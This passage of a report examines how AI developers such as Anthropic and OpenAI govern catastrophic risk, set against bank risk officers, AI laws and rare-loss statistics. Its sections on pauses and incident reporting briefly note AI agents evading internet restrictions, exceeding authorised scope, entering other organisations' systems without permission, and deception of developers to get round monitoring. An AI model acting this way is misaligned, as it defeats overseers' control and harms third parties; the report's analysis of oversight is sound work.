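On paper, Anthropic's RSO has a say in whether a risky activity goes ahead, which is the power that bank rules are least clear about. But the policy does not provide the protections that banks give their CROs. It does not give the RSO a separate reporting line to the directors, require the directors to approve the RSO's dismissal, or keep the RSO's pay from rising with the company's success. A founder may not need the first two protections, but a successor from outside the founding group probably would.

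### The board, the Trust and the founders

Anthropic's share prospectus describes a board committee on safety and risk. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the prospectus by a few months, gives this committee no role. Under the policy, Risk Reports go to the whole board.

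The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the appointment of the other three. Anthropic says the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. They can replace the directors they appoint but cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release over his objection, the Trust would have to persuade its four directors to outvote the other three.

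If the other three all sided with Amodei, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote against him. If each were 80% likely to do so, independently of the others, all four would do so only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). The Trust could replace a director who disagreed, but that takes time, and a release may be only days away.

Through a company called Founder LLC, the founders also hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases. But it also makes the founders hard to restrain, and at least one of them would be making the decision the directors wanted to stop.

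The founders can even abolish the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights also agrees, so any one founder could prevent it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that, in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control. thezvi likewise concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the two groups together can overrule the Trust.

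The Trust's independence is also uncertain. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Reuters, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). He now reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair and the sister of its chief executive. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee.

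Anthropic has also used a Nasdaq exemption for "controlled companies", which it qualifies for because the Trust controls a majority of the board. Under the exemption, its committee on nominations and governance does not have to be independent. This has allowed Daniela Amodei, an executive, to sit on the committee and help choose directors, even though the Trust's power exists to make the board more independent of management.

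There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a delay. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after tests revealed powerful hacking abilities, and it waited until June to release to the public a similar model with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped, but that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. A company has less to lose from a delay when no rival is about to overtake it, so the Mythos case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure.

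### OpenAI: advisers, a chief executive and a committee that can say no

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, managers can also decide without the group, so its members cannot block a release by withholding a recommendation.

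OpenAI also has a Head of Preparedness. When it advertised the job in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus shares, the duties included building tests of dangerous capabilities, working out how those capabilities might cause harm, and coordinating the safeguards. Someone who coordinates the safeguards is partly judging their own work when assessing whether those safeguards are good enough. The role is therefore closer to head of a technical safety team than to CRO.

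The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more formal power. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general as part of a corporate restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum authorises the SSC to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.

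This power is stronger than any that bank rules clearly give a CRO or a risk committee. It also covers dangers that the official measure misses, which bank limits handled worst. A committee at UBS with the same authority could have stopped the bank from buying more AAA-rated securities even though every one had passed the bank's checks.

The SSC can use this power only if it learns of a problem in time. Under the 2025 framework, the board can reverse management's decisions, and SSC members can review those decisions and ask for reports. But the right to ask is of little use if members don't know what to ask for. At Credit Suisse, risk staff knew about the Archegos position for months before top executives did.

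Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it does not have to publish much. She also worries that many of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, where the potential profits could sway them. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, while Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, serves only on the Foundation's board.

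In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The SSC therefore has a member who can judge the quality of safety tests and who hears the company's board discussions without sharing the directors' duties to shareholders.

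Because of the appointment, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is still an adviser. The center therefore loses his help in evaluating other developers' models as well as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that directors will use their strongest powers. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so it was not a case of directors stopping a dangerous model. But SSC members considering whether to halt a profitable release will probably remember that most of the directors who removed Altman left the board.

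### Who decided on Astra and the pauses?

OpenAI made several decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 that one would expect a risk function to influence. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, AFP reported. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its highest level of cyber risk.

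Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in response, according to the Press Trust of India. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

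OpenAI's rules give the decisions on the two releases to Altman or someone designated in his place. It is less clear whether they cover pauses in training. These accounts describe what OpenAI did, but not who made each decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether the SSC stepped in.

This makes it hard to learn much from the decisions. If the SSC ordered one of the pauses, that would be good evidence that a board committee can restrain a leading AI developer. If Altman ordered them all, they would show that he was willing to stop in 2026, when his company's agents had just caused public embarrassment. They would not show what happens when the chief executive wants to continue and someone else objects.

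The SSC's best-known power, halting releases, could not have prevented the incidents that led to the pauses, because they happened while OpenAI was training and testing models. To prevent them, the committee would have needed to use its authority over safety procedures, and its members would have had to know how the company was running those tests. Anthropic's RSO is better placed to prevent such incidents, because the RSO must approve relevant decisions on development as well as deployment.

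### What twelve companies have committed to

Other large developers mostly leave these decisions to their own managers. In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to review its response to a dangerous capability, and Microsoft gave the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance. Amazon's staff were to report worrying test results to the head of model development, the chief security officer and a lawyer. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model or demand more safeguards. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, set up a governance board that included its chief responsible AI officer and its head of technology risk. These companies may have changed their arrangements since.

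*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. It scores each company on 65 criteria derived from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores is a percentage, given with a supporting quotation from the framework and an explanation of the reasoning. A company's overall score is a weighted average of its 65 scores.

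Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best performer on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median.

The median score among the twelve companies for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. This implies that the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit.

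Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the combined best-practice score (75%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy good governance from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of AI are still being developed. If they are right, a company could appoint a proper risk officer without waiting for those methods to mature.

Companies with low scores may still do the work, since the researchers scored what each company had promised in writing and acknowledge that practice may differ. Microsoft, a large listed company, has an internal audit department regardless of what its AI framework says. OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness but apparently got no credit for a risk officer. The benchmark also comes largely from earlier work by one of the study's authors, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

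A company's commitments can also look better than its practice. Anthropic's 75% reflects how fully it had described the RSO's duties, but the RSO may well be an executive who also oversees model development. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, so its scores describe commitments that the company has partly replaced.

Even so, the lack of a written commitment matters. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. An employee who thinks a release is going ahead too soon needs to know whom to tell and who can stop it. If the company has not written this down, the answer will probably depend on who has the most influence at the time.

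### Scoring Anthropic and OpenAI on the bank index

The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI on the six components of Ellul and Yerramilli's Risk Management Index (RMI), using what the two companies have made public. Banks with higher RMI scores tended to have lower tail risk.

| RMI component | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who oversees risk across the company | Partly: the RSO, for catastrophic risk | Doubtful: the Head of Preparedness has a narrower, technical job |
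| That person is an executive officer | Undisclosed, because the policy does not name the RSO; probably yes if it is Kaplan | Undisclosed |
| He or she is among the five highest-paid executives | Undisclosed, for the same reason | Undisclosed |
| His or her cash pay as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay | Undisclosed, for the same reason | Undisclosed |
| Independent director with finance experience on the risk committee | Probably yes: Liddell | Not established |
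| Risk committee meets more often than average | Cannot be scored without an industry average | Cannot be scored without an industry average |

Anthropic probably meets two of the index's six components if the RSO counts as a CRO, and it might meet more. OpenAI might meet several but does not clearly meet any. These ranges overlap too much for the index to be used to rank the two companies. There are also no data on AI developers from which to derive the weights needed for a proper score.

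The exercise is more useful for showing where an index designed for banks goes wrong at an AI company. The index gives Anthropic credit for Liddell because, according to CMOtech, he was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. It would give OpenAI no credit for Christiano, who has spent years studying how AI systems could go wrong. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry would not count either, although it may be more useful than Liddell's for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

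The index's pay measure would also be misleading. Suppose Amodei and Kaplan each received a salary of $500,000 and no other pay. The RSO's pay would then equal the chief executive's, which the index would treat as a sign of great authority. But each would own more than $20 billion of shares. The index leaves shares out of the CRO's pay, so it would not count the RSO's main financial interest.

The index also has no component for the power to stop an activity, the area in which the two companies differ most from banks and from each other. The SSC's authority to halt a release would not raise OpenAI's score, nor would the RSO's right to withhold approval raise Anthropic's.

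## What does the law require AI developers to have?

Neither the European Union nor any of the three US states with frontier AI laws requires a developer to have a risk officer who answers to the board. The EU comes closest, in that signatories to its voluntary code of practice can satisfy part of the code by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or products. The state laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk.

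### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act leaves companies to decide who should do this. The detail is in the Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter describes four roles:

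- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a CRO, monitors how the company manages those risks and conducts risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit or someone similar tells the board or another independent body whether the company's processes are adequate.

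Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to the three lines model. The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible for" core activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Jared Kaplan could not fill this role at Anthropic if he still helps run model development, even if he is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

A company that signs the Code can comply without this separation. It commits only to defining responsibilities clearly and allocating them in a way that suits the company. If it adopts all four roles as described, the regulator presumes that it has met this commitment. A company whose chief scientist also monitored risk would lose that presumption and have to show that its arrangement was adequate. Small and medium-sized companies need only one executive to monitor risk, who may also run research. This exemption depends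 on the company's size, not on how dangerous its models are.

The Code also gives the risk executive less protection than US rules give a bank's CRO. Its description of the role includes no reporting line to the directors, no rule on who sets the executive's pay, and no power to halt a release. By contrast, the person responsible for assurance reports to the board or a similar body, so an internal auditor has a clearer route to the directors under the Code than a CRO does.

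Other parts of the Code could strengthen a risk function indirectly. Boards must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more at an AI developer than at a bank, because a risk team without it would have to ask the research department to run its tests. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including pay that discourages excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are examples, so a company need not adopt each one.

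### Who has signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four roles. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. DeepSeek is not listed either.

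Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show compliance by other means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. The main legal benefit of signing is therefore that a company knows in advance what the regulator will look for.

Until August 2026 the European Commission had little power to enforce the Code. In the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is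 higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests on safety covered security, outside evaluations of models, and monitoring after release. They did not cover how companies divide responsibility for risk. The topics covered are a natural place for a new regulator to start, because it is easier to check whether an outside evaluator tested a model than whether a risk officer has any influence.

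The first hard cases concern AI agents. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. In late November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If it asks who was responsible for the tests and who could have stopped them, the answers will provide early evidence of how well the Code's division of roles works.

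### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

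SB 53 requires the framework to cover "internal governance practices", which is the closest the law comes to regulating a company's structure. A developer could comply by describing a powerful chief risk officer who reports to the board, or by stating that the head of research makes every decision. The requirement is useful mainly to outsiders, who can compare what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues could score frameworks on their risk officers because companies had published the frameworks.

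Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. Under SB 813, state-approved private organisations would certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither bill became law in 2025, and as introduced, neither would have required developers to create a risk function.

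### Illinois: an auditor examines who has authority

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, goes further than the other two state laws. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance each year and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer counts as large if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million, wherever it is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each of the three state laws reaches any developer whose models people in that state can use.

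The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed, requires the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its controls. This is the most relevant clause for a risk function, though it does not require a developer to appoint anyone in particular. If the responsible officer has no staff or cannot meet with the chief executive, the auditor is supposed to find out. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

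Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not judge a bank chief risk officer's expertise or reporting line from public filings. The Illinois audits could eventually provide better evidence on AI developers than researchers have had on banks.

The auditor's independence is limited. The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities AAA. The audit also tests compliance with the statute, which leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

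The Act makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company's framework said that no model would be released without its risk officer's approval, overruling the officer could be illegal. But the company may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its commitments when they restricted its business, as Lehman did when it raised its risk limits.

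The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours. Its executives would probably worry more about bad publicity from an audit.

Illinois also requires large developers to give directors some information that does not pass through a risk officer. Developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it. A channel like this might have brought the warnings about Archegos to Credit Suisse's directors.

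### Which incidents must a company report?

Under the Illinois Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The Act defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

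By November 2026, three developers had disclosed incidents that might fall outside this definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, as well as testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. If nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, the Illinois Act would probably not require a report.

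The EU's Code has a lower threshold. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They must also update their risk assessment when a near miss gives them good reason to think it no longer holds. Illinois partly makes up for its narrow definition by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

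### The White House accord

An agreement between the White House and six companies also calls for directors to oversee risk. Like the EU's Code, it is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment
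- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a board committee

The committee's members must be independent, and both the auditors and the teams that run the controls must report to it, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This gives people inside the company a route to the directors, which the EU's Code does not clearly give a CRO. But none of the four layers is a risk function of the kind banks have. The internal team tests whether safeguards work, which is close to internal audit. Nobody has the job of arguing, before the company commits to training or releasing a model, that it should not do so at all.

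OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may or may not meet the requirement, since it is part of the foundation's board, not the company's. Meta, which rejected the EU's Code, has now promised a board committee and an outside auditor, but in a document that creates no legal duty.

The accord also sets no standard for the audits. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, it does not name a common auditor or test method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. In November, Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but her concern is reasonable. Without a shared standard, a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an evaluator to examine a few safeguards it already knows are sound.

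The signatories accepted that these steps might later be worth making into law. For now, federal policy concentrates on the models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 requests about a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials could learn a lot about a model in that time and still not know whether anyone at the company had objected to it.

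### What bank supervisors can do

The supervisors who enforce the US rule that large banks must have a CRO have much stronger powers than any AI authority. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year. The examiners can read internal documents, question staff and follow a disagreement as it happens. They also rate a bank's management and risk controls, and a poor rating can restrict what the bank may do.

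An examiner at an AI developer might read the first draft of a risk assessment and ask why the final version was more optimistic, but the AI Office usually sees only the final version. Signatories of the EU's Code must give the AI Office an unredacted report on a model by the time they release it, though they can sometimes delay the full report by 15 business days. In Illinois, an auditor will visit once a year.

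Under Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, bank supervisors can also order a bank to employ qualified officers and to submit its choices for their approval. They can remove an executive and ban that person from banking if they prove serious misconduct, such as dishonesty or a continuing disregard for the bank's safety. No AI authority in the EU or the three states can dismiss a developer's chief executive or make the company fill an empty risk post.

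Supervisors can stop a bank from growing. In February 2018, after scandals over fake customer accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from exceeding its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted more than seven years. It gave the bank's directors a strong financial reason to listen to their risk staff, because the bank missed out on new business every year its controls remained weak. A comparable order might forbid an AI developer to train a larger model until its risk function worked.

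The AI Office has one drastic power under the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. This would hurt a developer that depended on European customers, but it would do less about a model still in training or internal use, the stages at which the agents caused trouble in 2026.

Staffing is a further limit. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of that size could assign several people to each. But they also warned that the Act's computing-power threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

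The bank studies measured risk functions at companies whose examiners could demand changes. An AI developer that copied a bank's risk function today would have no such examiners. Even supervisors with strong powers may not use them in time, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

### Duties by jurisdiction

The table covers large developers of the most advanced models as of December 2026, including duties that start later.

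| Rules | Publish a framework | Report incidents | Outside audit | Organise the company in a given way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, without the Code | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | A summary, where necessary | Yes | No general audit, but outside evaluation of models with some exceptions | Clear division of roles; a separate risk executive is one way to comply |
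| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Every year from 2028 | No, but the auditor assesses the authority of senior staff |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | Yes, with no common standard | Internal checking team and independent board committee |

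## How do institutions estimate rare losses from little data?

To limit a danger, a risk officer needs some idea of how likely it is and how bad it could get. The officer can estimate ordinary losses by counting past cases, but no frontier AI developer has a record of catastrophes to count. Banks and nuclear regulators had little more data when they first estimated the worst losses in their fields. Banks extrapolated from the smaller losses they had seen, whereas nuclear engineers calculated the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts.

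### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company has the same probability p of a catastrophe every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to derive an upper bound on the risk when nothing has gone wrong. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

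p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five years without a disaster therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 45%. Even a company with a 30% chance of disaster each year would get through five years unharmed about one time in six (0.7^5 = 0.17). For longer records, doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n after n observations without an event. To show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 years without a disaster.

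The risk may be far below a bound of 45%, but the record provides almost no information about it, so anyone who believes the risk is small must have other reasons. Carter and Woolson, writing about small drug trials, warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients came to no harm.

The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed a bad event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. A developer that never checked whether criminals were misusing its model could also report no misuse.

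Pooling the records of several companies helps less than it seems to. Five developers with five clean years each have 25 company-years between them, which lowers the bound to 11%. But that figure assumes that the companies face the same risk independently. If they all train their models in much the same way, a flaw in the method could affect all of them at once.

The assumption of a constant probability fits AI worst. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) discusses this problem for self-driving cars. A record of safe driving applies to a particular system under particular conditions, so retraining the software or moving to another city makes it uncertain how relevant the old record is. The paper criticizes assessors for usually either counting all the old evidence or discarding it.

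If an AI developer released a new model every four months and discarded the records of earlier models, it would never have more than four months of data. Four months without a loss would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly loss probabilities above 99.99%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose giving the old evidence partial weight. In their example, a car has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, and the assessor wants to know whether it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with these beliefs, the 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter data eventually stops helping because it doesn't resolve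 the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

In this example the car stays the same and only the season changes. The earlier paper *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of reasoning to a new version of the car's software. In both cases, the assessor has to believe that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one. That is often reasonable for a software update that fixes faults. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the last, and the developer and its risk officer need to find out whether it is more dangerous, so they can't start by assuming that it probably isn't.

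A company can also limit its exposure while it gathers evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage of a car's deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance that the car will run safely for a limited period ahead. This works best when early failures are small, and offers less protection against a danger that could do its full damage the first time it occurs.

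### Value at risk and the calm years

Banks have far more data on market losses, because prices change every day. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined how five large US banks used this data to calculate value at risk (VaR), the loss they should exceed on only 1% of days. The banks used one to five years of market history, about three on average.

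Three of the five banks used historical simulation. In this method, a bank calculates what it would have gained or lost on its current positions on each day in its historical data, then ranks the results. With 800 days of data, the 1% VaR is the eighth-largest loss.

The method reacts slowly when markets change. Suppose that none of the 800 simulated losses is larger than $10 million. The market then changes, and the bank starts to lose more than $10 million on one day in ten. If its positions stay the same, the eighth-largest loss, which the bank reports as its VaR, cannot rise above $10 million until eight such days have occurred, which takes about 80 trading days. For almost four months, the bank's losses exceed its reported VaR ten times as often as they should.

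Something similar happened after June 2007, when the banks' histories still consisted mostly of calm years. Losses should have exceeded VaR on 1% of days, or two to three days a year. During the crisis they exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two. At those two, the average VaR was no more than 30% of the loss that was actually exceeded on 1% of days in that period. The banks' VaR estimates rose, but slowly until late 2008.

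Before the crisis, the same models had looked too cautious. Losses almost never exceeded VaR, and the average VaR was roughly twice the true 1% loss, partly because the banks' trading revenues included fees, which offset some of the losses. A trader in 2006 could fairly have complained that the limits were too tight.

An earlier study of six large US banks, cited by O'Brien and Szerszeń, had already found that VaR figures were cautious overall but that excess losses clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. The later version of their crisis study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that banks' VaR figures were too cautious again after the crisis.

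Better statistics would have helped somewhat. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a model that gives more weight to recent volatility. Losses beyond its estimates were less frequent during the crisis and did not cluster, but there were still too many, and the model overreacted to large single-day losses. It used only the bank's total trading revenue, so a risk officer could not have used it to decide which positions to cut. Their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably accurate before the crisis but too low during it.

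### The Advanced Measurement Approach

For operational risk, banks had much less data and tried to estimate a much rarer loss. The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from external events. It includes fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, so it is the type of bank risk most similar to the risk of an accident at an AI developer.

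Under the committee's Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank's required capital was the amount calculated by a model of these losses that the bank built itself, according to Better Regulation's copy of the rule, *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches*. Supervisors had to approve the model. US regulators made the approach compulsory for large banks.

*Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes how most banks estimated rare operational losses. A bank sorted its past losses into groups, such as external fraud in retail banking. For each group, it fitted one probability distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to the size of each loss. It then simulated many years by drawing a number of losses and a size for each, and added up the losses across groups. Its estimate was the yearly total that only one simulated year in a thousand would exceed,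 known as the 99.9% level. Many banks had no more than 10 to 15 years of real data to fit the distributions.

The estimate depended mostly on the distribution of loss sizes. Suppose a bank has recorded ten losses a year in one group for ten years, which gives it 100 losses to study. Over 1,000 years it would have 10,000. One huge loss usually dominates a very bad year, so the bank is in effect using 100 losses to guess the largest of 10,000.

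Banks often used a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are small and a few are enormous. One parameter, sigma, controls how large the rare losses get. If the typical (median) loss is $100,000, the once-in-1,000-years loss changes with sigma roughly as follows:

| Sigma | One loss in ten exceeds | One year in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $1.3 million | $170 million |
| 2.5 | $2.5 million | $1.1 billion |
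| 3.0 | $4.7 million | $7 billion |

From the first row to the last, the figure that determines the bank's capital rises about fortyfold, although the one it can check against its data rises less than fourfold. A single large loss can greatly change the estimate of sigma. That loss may be the most informative observation the bank has, even though statisticians would normally consider removing such an outlier.

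Ames and colleagues give a disguised example from a real US bank. Parameter values that implied required capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion all fitted the bank's data almost equally well, so the data gave no good reason to prefer one of the three figures.

Banks tried to supplement their own limited data with other banks' losses. The largest data-sharing group, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, had 65 member firms and about 350,000 recorded losses when Ames and colleagues wrote. To protect its members, it removed every detail about a loss except the region, business line and type of event. Other banks' fines for rigging the LIBOR interest rate could therefore raise the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped to set the rate, and that bank could not easily prove that the losses were irrelevant.

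Pooling loss data across banks added fewer independent cases than the total number of losses. Careless mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis led to lawsuits at many banks, but the models treated each loss as independent. A bank with no large losses of its own could not tell whether this was due to good management or luck.

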